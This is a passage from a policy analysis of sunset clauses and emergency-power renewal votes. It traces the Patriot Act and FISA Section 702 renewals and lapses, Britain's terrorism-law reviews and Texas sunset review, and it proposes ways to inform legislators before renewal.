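Ackerman's book *Before the Next Attack*, which grew out of his article, proposed the escalator for the United States as an ordinary statute. Minow (2006) replied in *The Constitution as Black Box During National Emergencies* that Congress could drop the rule by simple majority just when the supermajority vote came due. The Senate did something very similar when it abolished, by simple majority, its 60-vote threshold for most nominations in 2013 and for Supreme Court nominations in 2017. Minow's objection seems right about a statute but much weaker about a constitutional rule like South Africa's. Because governments can change statutes quickly when an emergency arises, Bjørnskov and Voigt leave them out of their study of emergency rules.

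She also doubts that time calms legislators, citing the 2006 renewal of the Patriot Act, more than four years after the attacks. The votes are mixed evidence for this. The House had passed the original Act with 84 percent of votes cast, but it approved the renewal in December 2005 by 251 to 174, or 59 percent. Opposition had grown considerably, and it would have blocked the renewal under Ackerman's rule, though it could not under a simple-majority rule. The Senate passed the renewal by 89 to 10, enough for any threshold he proposed.

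Minow also had doubts about the legislators who would have to refuse renewal. The executive controls what they know about the threat, and she saw little courage in the opposition of the time, whose resistance to secret domestic spying she called "flabby". To address the executive's control of information, Ackerman proposed giving opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency. Minow thought no governing party would agree to this.

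Minow and Ackerman disagree about what protects people. Minow considers terrorism a chronic condition, so she expects any scheme that relies on an emergency ending to fail, and she would rather list rights that the government may never suspend. Ackerman puts renewal votes first because he thinks a president in a panic can always find lawyers to stretch a text. The two positions are compatible, and section 37 of South Africa's constitution includes both renewal votes and a list of protected rights.

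Tribe and Gudridge (2004) answered Ackerman within months in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, objecting to fashionable talk of leaving the Constitution behind in times of danger. Ackerman had considered a related worry, that officials will use emergency provisions for middling crises if they have them, but he thought attacks would come too often for judges to manage each one without such provisions.

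The escalator can also end a power that the country needs. At the 80 percent stage, 88 of the 435 House members could stop an extension. So could 21 of the 100 senators, about half as many as can block an ordinary renewal in the Senate. Ackerman would lower the threshold by one step every two months after an emergency ended, so a government that had lost an 80 percent vote would wait six months before a simple majority could declare a new emergency. If an attack came in the first weeks, a new declaration would still need 80 percent. Congress would probably have reached that threshold after September 11, but it might never do so for a slow-moving threat, such as an insurgency that mostly affects one region.

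### What happened across countries

Emergency powers are common enough to study statistically. Bjørnskov and Voigt report that nine out of ten constitutions contain them and that at least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2019. At the beginning of May 2020, 99 countries were under a state of emergency.

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney 2020) compared sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 percent more likely to erode, meaning to lose some of its democratic features, under a state of emergency. This is a relative increase, so if a democracy had a 4 percent chance of eroding in a given year (an invented number), an emergency would raise it to 7 percent. The first edition, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), estimated 59 percent, so the figure depends a good deal on how the analysis is set up.

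The earlier title also points to the main difficulty, since a fever can be a symptom. A democracy already in trouble is more likely both to declare an emergency and to erode, and their data cannot fully separate emergencies that cause erosion from those that are symptoms of it. Nor can a drafter use a result about emergencies in general to decide whether a legislature or a president should hold the power of renewal.

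In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) examined 853 emergency declarations and classed 115 of them, or 13 percent, as unlawful. An emergency counted as unlawful if the government broke the rules in declaring it, exceeded its powers during it, or kept it past the maximum term. They found that autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies, and that there were more violations after political turmoil than after natural disasters.

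They also found that emergencies were more likely to be unlawful where a second chamber had to approve them. A constitution that requires two approvals gives a government an additional rule to break, so this finding is not necessarily an argument against involving more people. It may mean that strict procedures provoke evasion, or only that they make evasion visible, and the two explanations would call for opposite advice.

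In the pandemic the pattern by type of government reversed. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies and where the rule of law was better. More permissive emergency provisions also went with more violations, which counts against the idea that strict rules alone cause them. The New Statesman (2021) cited a finding by International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports democracy, that 61 percent of nations had imposed restrictions that were "illegal, disproportionate, indefinite or unnecessary". That figure is harder to use because a country needed to meet only one of the four criteria, and only "indefinite" concerns renewal.

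Consent rules seem to restrain governments least when they have most reason to abuse emergency powers. Bjørnskov and Voigt built an index of these powers that separates how hard it is to declare an emergency from how much the executive gains by it. One chapter of *State of Emergency* reports that governments declare more emergencies after natural disasters when declaring is easy, but that ease of declaration makes no such difference when the cause is political turmoil.

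The powers an emergency gives the executive appear to matter more than how hard it is to declare one. In natural disasters between 1990 and 2011, in up to 122 countries, more people died where the constitution gave the executive greater emergency powers, after allowing for the number of people affected. The difficulty of declaring an emergency had no clear overall relation to deaths. However, the link with greater powers was the same whether or not the government had declared an emergency, so it is doubtful that the use of those powers caused the deaths. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?*, found that across 850 emergencies, countries took longer to recover their earlier level of rights where the executive had more power to gain. This gives drafters a reason to shorten the list of powers before arguing about the size of the majority.

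A renewal rule also limits only the powers that a government chooses to use under it. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* considers three ways terrorism might damage a democracy and tentatively ranks emergency powers below the growth of the security apparatus and the corrosion of politics. Bjørnskov and Voigt conclude that governments used executive decrees during the pandemic as a substitute for declaring an emergency. The Israel Democracy Institute describes something similar in India under Prime Minister Narendra Modi, where a long series of presidential orders amounted to undeclared rule by decree.

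South Africa did the same in 2020, despite section 37. The government fought Covid-19 under the Disaster Management Act, an ordinary statute. A state of disaster under that Act lasts three months, after which a minister can extend it a month at a time without a vote in parliament. The government used the Act to impose one of the world's stricter lockdowns and kept the state of disaster going from March 2020 to April 2022. Under section 37, it would have needed the votes of 60 percent of the Assembly from about the fourth month, and the governing party held 57.5 percent of the seats.

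The government may have had good reasons, since a disaster law suits an epidemic and leaves constitutional rights formally in force. But if a demanding majority applies only to a declared state of emergency, the protector can avoid it by not declaring one. A drafter who wants the majority to matter has to attach it to the acts themselves, such as detaining people without trial or confining them to their homes for more than a few weeks.

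## Informing the renewal decision

A large majority is a weak check if the people voting do not know how the protector has used its power. In 2010 and 2011, Congress renewed a Patriot Act surveillance power when most members did not know that the government was secretly using it to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. The act's temporary provisions reached an end date ten times between 2005 and 2020.

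### Sixteen provisions, then three

When Congress passed the Patriot Act in October 2001, it set sixteen of its surveillance provisions to expire on December 31, 2005. Several of them amended the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, or FISA. Under that law, agents apply for orders to a special court, which sits in secret and normally hears only the government. In 2004 Congress added one more provision with the same end date. Liu (2021), in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*, explains the three that caused the most dispute:

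- Section 215 let agents demand "any tangible thing" for an intelligence or terrorism investigation. Before 2001 they could demand records only from transport carriers, hotels, storage facilities and vehicle rental firms, and had to show specific facts suggesting that the person concerned was a foreign agent.
- Section 206 allowed "roving" wiretaps, which follow a target who keeps changing phones. The court could order companies to help without naming them in advance.
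- The "lone wolf" provision of 2004 allowed surveillance of a foreigner engaged in international terrorism without evidence linking him to any group. In August 2001 FBI agents had suspected Zacarias Moussaoui of planning an attack with airliners, but the bureau did not ask the court for permission to search his laptop because it thought it could not show such a link.

Both chambers passed renewal bills in July 2005. A dispute over gag orders then held up the final version, and Congress twice extended all the provisions for a few weeks. In March 2006 it made fourteen of the original sixteen permanent. It renewed three other provisions until the end of 2009 and put new conditions on two of them. Under the original text of Section 215, agents seeking records had only to state that the records were for an investigation. They now had to give the court facts showing reasonable grounds to believe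 that the records were relevant to one. When a roving wiretap moved to a new phone or place, agents had to tell the court within ten days.

### Renewing a program that few members knew about

Congress was not ready in 2009 either. It extended the three provisions for two months in a defense spending law, then for one year in February 2010, three months in February 2011 and four years in May 2011. Lynch recalls that House members cast at least seven votes on the provisions in 2011, counting procedural ones. On May 26, with the powers due to expire at midnight, the Senate turned a small-business bill into the renewal, and the House passed it at 7:56 p.m. President Obama was abroad, so a machine signed it for him, the first time a U.S. president had signed a bill that way.

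Members learned little from any of these votes about what they were renewing. Soon after September 11, 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun collecting telephone "metadata", meaning the numbers on each call and its date, time and length, but not what people said. From 2006 the FISA court approved this under Section 215. Its orders required phone companies to hand over the records of all their customers' calls daily.

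In 2010 the intelligence committees asked the executive to give every member of Congress access to information about the program before the vote. The executive supplied a classified paper. Members could read it only in secure rooms and for a limited time, and they could not bring their staff or discuss the paper with them afterwards. The executive sent papers again in 2011, and the Senate committee shared them with other senators, but the House committee did not share them with other representatives.

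Even a member who knew about the program could do little with the knowledge. In May 2011, Ron Wyden, who sat on the Senate committee, warned the Senate that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, but secrecy rules prevented him from explaining the interpretation.

The Justice Department acknowledged in a September 2009 letter that it had never relied on the lone wolf provision, yet Congress extended it six more times. Its defenders could say that a power meant for rare cases like Moussaoui's does little harm while unused. But the votes also suggest that information alone may not change a renewal decision when legislators see no downside to keeping the power.

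### The ruling of May 2015

In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked. The American Civil Liberties Union sued to stop the telephone program. It lost in the trial court, but on May 7, 2015, a federal appeals court in New York, the Second Circuit, ruled in *ACLU v. Clapper* that Section 215 did not authorize the program.

Section 215 required records to be "relevant to an authorized investigation". The government did not claim that most of the records were relevant to any particular investigation. It wanted to store them all because some might become useful later, and its applications listed many terrorist groups at once. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, had concluded that this treated "essentially all telephone records" as relevant to essentially all terrorism investigations. The judges agreed,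 and added that the government's reasoning would also have let it collect everyone's financial and medical records.

The government also argued that Congress had approved the program by renewing Section 215 in 2010 and 2011 without changing it. Courts often presume that legislators who re-enact a law accept judges' existing interpretation of it. The judges refused to presume this here because the FISA court's interpretation had been secret and the executive had kept knowledge of it to a minimum. They said that finding approval "would ignore reality".

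They agreed that a court should not normally count how many legislators knew of an interpretation. When an interpretation is public, anyone who dislikes it can complain to a representative, so if legislators have never heard of it, it is probably uncontroversial. But nobody outside government could complain about the telephone program. Legislators depend on outsiders to tell them which of the many laws they renew deserve attention, so a classified briefing for every member would have been better than what Congress got, but still a poor substitute for publishing the interpretation.

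If the government had won this argument, each uninformed renewal would have strengthened its claim to a power that Congress had never debated. Drafters can prevent this by stating that renewal does not approve any interpretation that the protector has not published. The government would likely object that publication helps terrorists avoid surveillance, and a terrorist who learns that the NSA logs every call may indeed stop telephoning. But the government could have published its reading of "relevant" without revealing a single target. Congress kept a version of the program after debating it openly.

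The Second Circuit did not order the program to stop. The judges thought it prudent to let Congress debate first, because Section 215 would expire on June 1, according to *ACLU v. Clapper*, a summary of the case by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. An approaching end date can give judges a reason to leave an unlawful program running, in this case for a few weeks.

### The lapse of 2015 and the USA FREEDOM Act

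After ten days of filibusters and failed votes in the Senate, the three provisions lapsed on June 1, 2015. A day later Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act and President Obama signed it. The Act renewed the provisions until December 2019 but ended bulk collection under Section 215. Each request now had to identify a specific person, account, address or device. In terrorism investigations, agents could also go one step further. If Alice's records showed that she had called Bob, they could obtain the records of Bob's calls as well.

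First Branch Forecast credits the end date for this result. Supporters of an unchanged renewal had lost credibility, and many members had not been in Congress to vote for the original Act. Lynch partly agrees. She thinks that without an end date, Congress would have kept arguing about the program and might have left it intact.

The sequence fits Lauenroth's account, in which a leak starts the debate and the deadline makes it serious, since Congress took nearly two years to act on what Snowden had revealed. The ruling three weeks earlier must also have helped, since renewing the law unchanged would no longer clearly have kept the program lawful.

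Even the narrower program had problems. In June 2018 the NSA announced that, because of faulty data from phone companies, it had received records it had no authority to receive, and that it was deleting three years' worth. By March 2019 newspapers were reporting that the agency might end the program. This time the public could follow the problems, and in March 2020 the House passed a bill that would have abolished the program's legal authority.

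### The lapse of 2020

That bill would also have barred the government from using Section 215 to obtain cellphone location data. According to the EFF, a digital rights group, it would have renewed the section for three years, and the House passed it without committee revisions or floor amendments. The three provisions expired on March 15, after a three-month extension. FPRI's *The FBI's FISA Process Is Broken* (2020) recounts that the Senate passed a 77-day extension on March 16, and that the pandemic then pushed the matter aside. The House did not take up the extension. In May the Senate passed an amended version of the House bill, and President Trump said he would veto it. The House asked for negotiations on June 1, but the bill went no further.

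The three provisions ended because the two chambers were arguing about wider changes to FISA, not because Congress had examined them and decided that the country could do without them. The law on business records and roving wiretaps returned to its wording of October 25, 2001, so agents can again demand records only from four kinds of business and need specific facts about the person the records concern.

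A savings clause keeps the expired versions in force for investigations that began, or possible offenses that occurred, before the end date. Investigations of long-lived groups can last for many years, so agents could still obtain an order under Section 215 today if the FBI opened the investigation before March 2020. One cannot tell from the statute how many such investigations remain open. The Congressional Research Service (2024) still listed the provisions as expired four years after they lapsed.

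| End date | What Congress did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2005 | Extended everything for five weeks | Unchanged |
| February 3, 2006 | Extended everything into March | Unchanged |
| March 2006 | Made fourteen provisions permanent and renewed three to 2009 | Fourteen converted, two narrowed, one unchanged |
| December 31, 2009 | Extended three for two months | Unchanged |
| February 28, 2010 | Extended three for a year | Unchanged |
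| February 28, 2011 | Extended three for three months | Unchanged |
| May 27, 2011 | Extended three for four years | Unchanged |
| June 1, 2015 | Renewed three with limits after a one-day lapse | Narrowed |
| December 15, 2019 | Extended three for three months | Unchanged |
| March 15, 2020 | Did not renew | Ended, with a savings clause |

Congress renewed the powers unchanged at seven of the ten sunset dates, but five of those renewals lasted three months or less, which mostly shows that Congress was late. The other five dates brought longer decisions. Two of these, in 2010 and 2011, renewed the powers unchanged when few members knew about the bulk collection. The two decisions after 2011 both reduced the powers. Five cases are too few to prove that information made the difference, particularly as the 2020 lapse had other causes.

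The table also shows only what happened to the statute, not how the government used it. In 2006 Congress tightened the wording of Section 215, but in the same year the government began using it to collect telephone records in bulk, a much wider use than before.

### Britain's renewal debates

British legislators voted on renewal more often than Congress did, but with less effect. On November 21, 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Eight days later Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, which banned the Irish Republican Army, widened police powers of arrest and let ministers exclude suspects from Great Britain. According to Anderson's *The Independent Review of Terrorism Laws*, both houses had to approve the powers every six months, and from March 1976 every year. None of these votes led to repeal. In 1983 the government's reviewer, Lord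 Jellicoe, criticised the debates as brief and perfunctory.

The procedure gave members little reason to prepare. The home secretary laid an order before Parliament, and members could approve or reject it but not amend it, so anyone who thought one of the powers had gone too far had to vote against them all. By contrast, Congress could narrow Section 215 in 2015 because the renewal was an ordinary bill.

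After September 11, Parliament allowed ministers to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial, subject to renewal. PSA Parliaments' *Sunset Clauses in Anti-Terrorism Laws* (2016) reports that four people spoke in the House of Lords debate on renewing that power in 2003, including the minister proposing it. Britain's highest court later found the detentions incompatible with human rights law. In 2005, Parliament replaced detention with control orders, which restricted where suspects could live and whom they could meet. Only thirteen members of the House of Commons attended the first debate on renewing control orders, in 2006. The Commons usually allowed ninety minutes for such debates, and members spent much of that time complaining that it was too short.

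They also complained that they knew too little. The University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* quotes Baroness Neville-Jones in a 2009 debate on holding suspects longer before charge. She said she could not support a change with real implications for security after so short a debate, "uninformed about the current terrorist threat".

In 2011 Parliament replaced control orders with milder terrorism prevention and investigation measures (TPIMs) and gave the power to impose them a five-year term. During the debates a member asked whether the five-yearly review would be more thorough than the annual "on-the-nod" one, and the minister said he expected a considered review.

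In October 2016, a committee spent 32 minutes on the renewal. The government had published its figures on the use of TPIMs an hour and a half before the meeting, and opposition members seem not to have seen them. The committee received no information on whether the measures worked. Five days later, on October 31, the whole House approved the order without debate. Having imposed six new TPIMs in three months, the government may well have had good reasons to keep the power, but the Commons never asked it to explain them.

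The renewal votes were occasionally contested. By convention the Lords do not reject renewal orders, but in 2009 some members forced a vote on rejecting the renewal of control orders and lost by 135 to 48. In 2010 opponents lost by only 57 to 49 and would have won if five members had switched sides.

The change a year later owed more to an election. Anderson attributes the loosening of terrorism law from 2010 to 2012 mainly to the manifestos of the two parties that formed the new government, although judgments from the European Court of Human Rights prompted two of the five main changes. One of those two ended the power to stop and search people without suspicion, which police had used more than 250,000 times in the year to March 2009. Renewal votes had kept control orders before Parliament for six years, but even the closest vote had not ended the orders.

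### Reviewers with access to secret material

Britain's renewal votes did lead to one useful institution. In 1977 the home secretary commissioned an outside review to reassure people worried about civil liberties before the next renewal vote. Since 1984 a reviewer has reported every year. The reviewer is not a government official, can read secret files and interview intelligence officers, and publishes the findings. Anderson, who held the post when he wrote, says ministers find it harder to dismiss critics by claiming to know something the critics don't, because the reviewer has seen the same files.

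He gives examples of reviewers' influence. The first review, by Lord Shackleton in 1978, led the government to publish quarterly statistics and cut the maximum detention at ports to seven days. Lord Carlile, the reviewer from 2001 to 2011, knew from the files how dangerous some suspects were and still recommended that control orders last no more than two years. Parliament adopted that limit for TPIMs. The Treasury accepted all twelve of Anderson's recommendations on freezing suspects' assets.

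Reviewers have had less success when ministers valued a power. In 1987 Viscount Colville recommended letting the power to exclude suspects from parts of the country lapse, but it survived for another decade. Anderson admits that members tend to use the reports selectively in politically charged debates. The October 2016 failure came even though a reviewer had reported on TPIMs every year since they began, so the information either did not reach the members voting or did not interest them. Anderson had a stake in defending his own office, and he noted that nobody had yet systematically tested reviewers' influence.

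The reviewer also depends on the government for his position. Anderson describes how three strangers got a meeting at his law chambers by pretending to want legal advice, then told him that the home secretary wanted to appoint him. Since 2013 a panel has had to draw up a list of candidates through an open process, but ministers still choose from it and decide whether to reappoint the reviewer, up to a limit of ten years.

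Formal powers do not guarantee that a government will listen. Australia gave its equivalent, the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor, a detailed statute and the power to summon witnesses, who could go to prison for refusing to appear. In 2013 the monitor complained that the government had made no apparent response to any of the 21 recommendations in his report from the year before. In March 2014 a new government introduced a bill to abolish the post, arguing in part that its predecessor had ignored the monitor's advice. The new government later decided to keep the post.

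### The American board

The nearest equivalent in the United States is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose analysis of Section 215 the Second Circuit adopted. The board's public report helped open a secret legal theory to debate by judges and legislators, but it was published in 2014, after the leaks, too late to inform the renewals of 2010 and 2011.

The board has five seats and needs three members to conduct oversight business, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). The president nominates members and the Senate confirms them for six-year terms. In January 2025 President Trump fired the three Democrats, one of whom was about to leave anyway, and only Beth Williams, a Republican, remained. According to The Record, the board cannot open or close projects without a quorum, though its staff can continue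 work it had already approved.

Two of the fired members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. Their complaint, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, alleged that the firings would "starve Congress of the information it needs to legislate". A district judge ruled in their favor in May 2025, but the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended the ruling that July until it could decide the appeal. In November 2026, the members' lawyer argued to the appeals judges that Congress had shown it wanted the board to be independent by moving it out of the president's executive office and deleting a key clause from its statute (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*).

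The board's staff published a report on Section 702 shortly before a renewal vote due in April 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), which supports the program, summarizes the report's findings. FBI searches for Americans' communications fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025, and 98.5 percent of them followed the rules. The staff also worried that the new rules might be deterring agents from making proper searches.

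Congress thus had far more information than the Commons committee had in 2016. But on the disputed question of whether a new definition would draw in small businesses, the report relied on the Justice Department's assurance that it had applied the definition narrowly. A full board with members of both parties might have reached the same conclusions, but opponents of the program would have had more reason to believe them. If the appeals court sides with the president, he will be able to remove any member whose reports he dislikes, and could do so before the next renewal.

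### Staffed review in Texas

The most developed system for informing renewal votes deals with ordinary agencies, not security powers. Since 1977 Texas has given most state agencies an end date, typically every twelve years. Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) sets out the steps:

1. The agency writes a report on its own work, including problems it has found.
2. The commission's staff examine the agency against criteria set in statute, take confidential comments from the public and publish their recommendations.
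3. The commission, made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, holds a hearing and then votes on what to recommend.
4. The legislature must pass a bill to keep the agency. If it does not, the agency may take up to a year to wind up its business.

One statutory criterion, which would have been valuable in 2010, requires reviewers to ask whether the agency does anything the law does not authorize and, if so, on what authority and whether it is necessary. Confidential comments also let employees and people the agency regulates report problems before their names or words become public.

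The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission reports in *Impact of Sunset Reviews* that it has carried out 603 reviews since 1977. They led to the abolition of 42 agencies and programs, and the legislature merged another 54 or moved their work elsewhere. About 7 percent of reviews therefore ended in abolition, or 16 percent if mergers and transfers count. These rates somewhat understate the risk to an agency that can be abolished, since some reviews cover bodies, such as river authorities, that are exempt from abolition.

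Mergers and transfers raise the problem of conversion again. In 2025 the Texas legislature abolished the state's Lottery Commission by declining to pass its renewal bill, but moved the lottery to the state's licensing department.

Changes short of abolition are far more common. The legislature has enacted 80 percent of the commission's recommendations since 2001, including ending low-risk licenses for cemetery brokers and guard dog trainers. This high rate is not conclusive evidence of the commission's influence, because most of its members are legislators, who may avoid recommending what their colleagues would reject. Still, while both Texas and Britain renewed most of what came before them, the Texas legislature regularly changed what it renewed, far more often than Britain did.

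Sunset review can also make an agency larger. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues that interest groups have used it to expand government. An agency's renewal bill must pass for the agency to survive, so the bill is an attractive place to add other measures. Bills that renew security powers have the same weakness, because any faction can attach its demands to a bill that legislators are afraid to reject.

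Some of what makes the Texas reviews useful would be hard to reproduce in reviews of a secret power. Barbers know the state licenses them and can testify about it, but people under surveillance usually do not know they are being watched. Staff reviewing a surveillance power would need security clearances, and someone would have to speak for people who cannot appear for themselves. The Second Circuit suggested that it had disagreed with the FISA court partly because it had heard both sides.

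### Making the vote depend on a report

A drafter can write these lessons into the grant. Six months before the end date, an outside reviewer would publish how often the protector used each power, what those uses achieved, what errors occurred and how the protector interpreted each clause. Every legislator entitled to vote could read the secret part of the report with one aide who has security clearance. If the report was late, the renewing body could extend the power only once, for at most three months.

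This would change the protector's incentives. A president who left the oversight board without a quorum would risk losing his own surveillance powers, because nobody could write the report those powers depended on. He could still fill the board with allies, so the statute would have to reserve seats for the opposition and forbid firing members without cause. The courts might not uphold the ban on firing.

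The rule could also end a useful power because a report was late, which is why it needs the short extension. A simple majority in Congress could waive the requirement, just as Minow said it could drop Ackerman's rising majorities. But members would have to do so in a recorded vote, and their opponents could tell voters that they had renewed the power without wanting to know how the government had used it.

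## Planning what happens when the power lapses

Section 702 of FISA lapsed on June 12, 2026. The next day the National Security Agency was still lawfully collecting foreigners' emails and phone calls under it. An activity can outlast the power that authorized it by months or years, so a drafter who sets an end date also has to decide what the protector may do afterwards.

### Eighteen years of Section 702

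Section 702 let the government watch many people on a single approval. Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence sent the FISA court a "certification", which set out how agencies would choose targets and how they would handle and search what they collected. After the court approved it, the government could send "directives" ordering American phone, email and cloud companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. Agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). When an American writes to a target, the agencies receive those messages too.

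Congress set an end date every time it dealt with the power.

| When Congress acted | What it did | New end date |
|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | Enacted Section 702 | December 31, 2012 |
| December 2012 | Renewed it unchanged | December 31, 2017 |
| December 2017 | Extended it in a spending bill | January 19, 2018 |
| January 2018 | Renewed it with some privacy protections | December 31, 2023 |
| December 2023 | Extended it in the annual defense bill | April 19, 2024 |
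| April 2024 | Renewed it with limits on FBI searches, but let the government compel more kinds of company | April 20, 2026 |
| April 18, 2026 | Extended it for ten days | April 30, 2026 |
| Late April 2026 | Extended it for 43 days | June 12, 2026 |

The early terms ran for more than four years each. No term since 2023 has been longer than two years, probably because fewer members of Congress trusted the FBI with the power. The 2024 renewal both narrowed and widened the power. Goitein (2026), a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, which campaigns for tighter surveillance law, told the Senate that the renewal let the government demand help from a "dizzying range" of American companies and organizations.

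On April 29, 2026, the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal of Section 702. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* describes a bill that would have FBI lawyers approve searches for Americans' information, have the intelligence director's office review every such search monthly, and make knowingly breaking the rules a crime. The bill had no warrant requirement. House leaders allowed no amendments and attached the bill, together with a ban on a Federal Reserve digital currency, to an unrelated Senate bill. On June 5, a Senate vote to take it up failed, 47 to 52.

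On June 11 House leaders tried to extend the power by twenty days, to July 2. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reports that 19 Republicans and all but seven Democrats voted no. The procedure the leaders used required two thirds of the votes, but with that many opponents the bill would probably have fallen short of a simple majority too.

Most Democrats objected to President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing official and loyalist, as temporary director of national intelligence. Some Republicans wanted a warrant rule. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, denies that Pulte was the only cause of the lapse and blames leaders who blocked votes on reform (*The FISA Section 702 Debate*, 2026). The two stopgaps support that view, since Congress was already struggling to agree in April. The appointment may still have driven away the votes that a twenty-day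 extension needed. Because 52 senators opposed the long renewal, this lapse differed from one that a minority of 41 forces on the rest, although many of the 52 wanted the power back on other terms.

### Why collection went on

A savings clause kept Section 702 collection going, as one did for the Patriot Act's expired provisions. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that any order, authorization or directive already issued "shall continue in effect until the date of the expiration" of that document. The FISA court keeps its oversight in the meantime, and companies that comply remain protected from lawsuits.

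How long collection can continue after the power lapses therefore depends on when the court last approved a certification. According to the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026), the last approval was on March 17, 2026. Collection can continue until March 17, 2027, which is 278 days after the lapse. If Section 702 had ended on April 20, as the 2024 law provided, collection could have continued for 331 days. Members who voted for a two-year renewal in 2024 had in effect allowed nearly three years of collection. A government that expected to lose such a power could seek a new approval just before the end date and gain almost another year of collection.

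Banner and Backbone, citing The Intercept, reports that Jay Clayton, who became director of national intelligence after Pulte, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected. Clayton wanted Congress to restore the law and had reason to stress the damage, so his testimony counts heavily against the warnings of June, when House Speaker Mike Johnson said "roughly 65 percent" of the president's daily briefing depended on the power and supporters predicted that the agencies would be flying blind. But Clayton was describing volume, and the agencies could have lost a few valuable sources without much change in the total. It is also less clear whether the savings clause lets the government serve a directive on a company that had never received one.

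The savings clause removed much of the pressure to renew. Roll Call reported in July that lawmakers had moved on to other business, and quoted Representative Derrick Van Orden describing the program as "sort of dark, it's not really dark". The reduced pressure helped members who wanted reform, because their colleagues could refuse an unchanged renewal without fearing an immediate loss of intelligence. But it also gave leaders who opposed a warrant vote less reason to allow one in order to save the program.

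### Whether companies will keep complying

Clayton still argued for a quick renewal because, he said, internet companies might refuse to comply. Some experience supports him. Restore the Fourth, a group that campaigns against mass surveillance, acknowledges that during the 2024 debate one provider wrongly believed it could stop cooperating if the statute lapsed.

Critics call the danger of "going dark" a myth. Eddington (2026) argues this for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The FISA Section 702 Lapse “Going Dark” Myth*, and the civil liberties groups EPIC and the Brennan Center agree. The Brennan Center points out that a company that refuses a valid directive faces fines of $250,000 a day or more, while one that complies cannot be sued for it. The fine may be a weaker deterrent than it sounds, since at the minimum rate it would total about $70 million over the whole 278 days, which the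 largest technology companies could pay. The immunity is the stronger argument, because it leaves a company's lawyers with little reason to advise refusal.

The FISA court has ruled on a similar clause. In 2007 Yahoo refused directives under the Protect America Act, a predecessor of Section 702, and the act expired in February 2008 while the case was pending. The court held that the directives still bound Yahoo and that the court could still enforce them. According to the Congressional Research Service, the appeals court upheld the order without addressing that point. Roll Call's statement in July that nobody had tested the theory in court was right about the present clause but left out the Yahoo ruling, its closest precedent.

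The Brennan Center also says that the court could compel a reluctant company immediately. But the order against Yahoo took about five months. Much of that time went to constitutional arguments, which the court would probably settle faster today, but a determined company could still interrupt collection for a while.

The officials' warning is much stronger for the period after March 17, 2027, when the directives expire and companies are no longer required to help or protected when they do. Senator John Cornyn and the security scholar Adam Klein have argued that the government might not have enough time to get new court orders if Congress waits until then. Goitein replies that filing for new certifications is enough to extend the old ones until the court rules. Such an extension would help if Congress renewed the law at the last minute, but if Congress does nothing, the Congressional Research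 Service expects collection on this model to end.

Agencies would then generally have to ask the FISA court for a separate order for each target, showing probable cause that the person is a foreign power or its agent. The court issues a few hundred such orders a year, so agencies could not move most of the 349,823 targets to this procedure. In June Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley asked the administration to look for other methods and, "if necessary", to draft an executive order authorizing surveillance to fill the gap. Presidents already authorize collection abroad by executive order. Such an order probably could not compel American companies the way a directive does, but it could replace part of the lapsed program without a vote in Congress.

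### The dispute over a warrant

The critics still want a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' communications, which Congress left out in 2024. The FBI reported 119,383 such searches in 2022 and 5,518 in 2024, though the number rose by a third in 2025. Goitein thinks the true number may be much higher, because the FBI has failed to track all its searches. In March 2026, the FISA court objected to search filters that let analysts pull out Americans' messages without the legally required approvals and records. Officials missed a September deadline to declassify that ruling, so members of Congress have not seen the latest judgment on how well the agencies follow their internal rules, even as they argue over whether those rules are enough.

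Supporters of the current rules say the Constitution does not require a warrant to read what the government already lawfully holds. *Section 702*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, compares this to a tax fraud investigation, where the FBI does not need a warrant to get a suspect's returns from the tax service. The FISA court has held four times that such a search is not a separate event under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. But a federal trial judge in New York disagreed in late 2024, in the case of a man convicted of supporting terrorism. The tax comparison also supports the critics' case, since federal law generally requires a judge's order before the FBI can see a person's returns in an investigation that is not about tax.

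### Renewal through a larger bill

President Trump said on June 17 that he would not approve a renewal unless Congress also passed the SAVE America Act, his bill on voter identification and elections. In November the Democrats won both chambers, and they will take control in January 2027. Supporters of the power in both parties then hurried to renew it before the handover. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, said it would be "a very different 702" if Congress waited until the first months of 2027 (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Republican senator Mike Rounds described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill.

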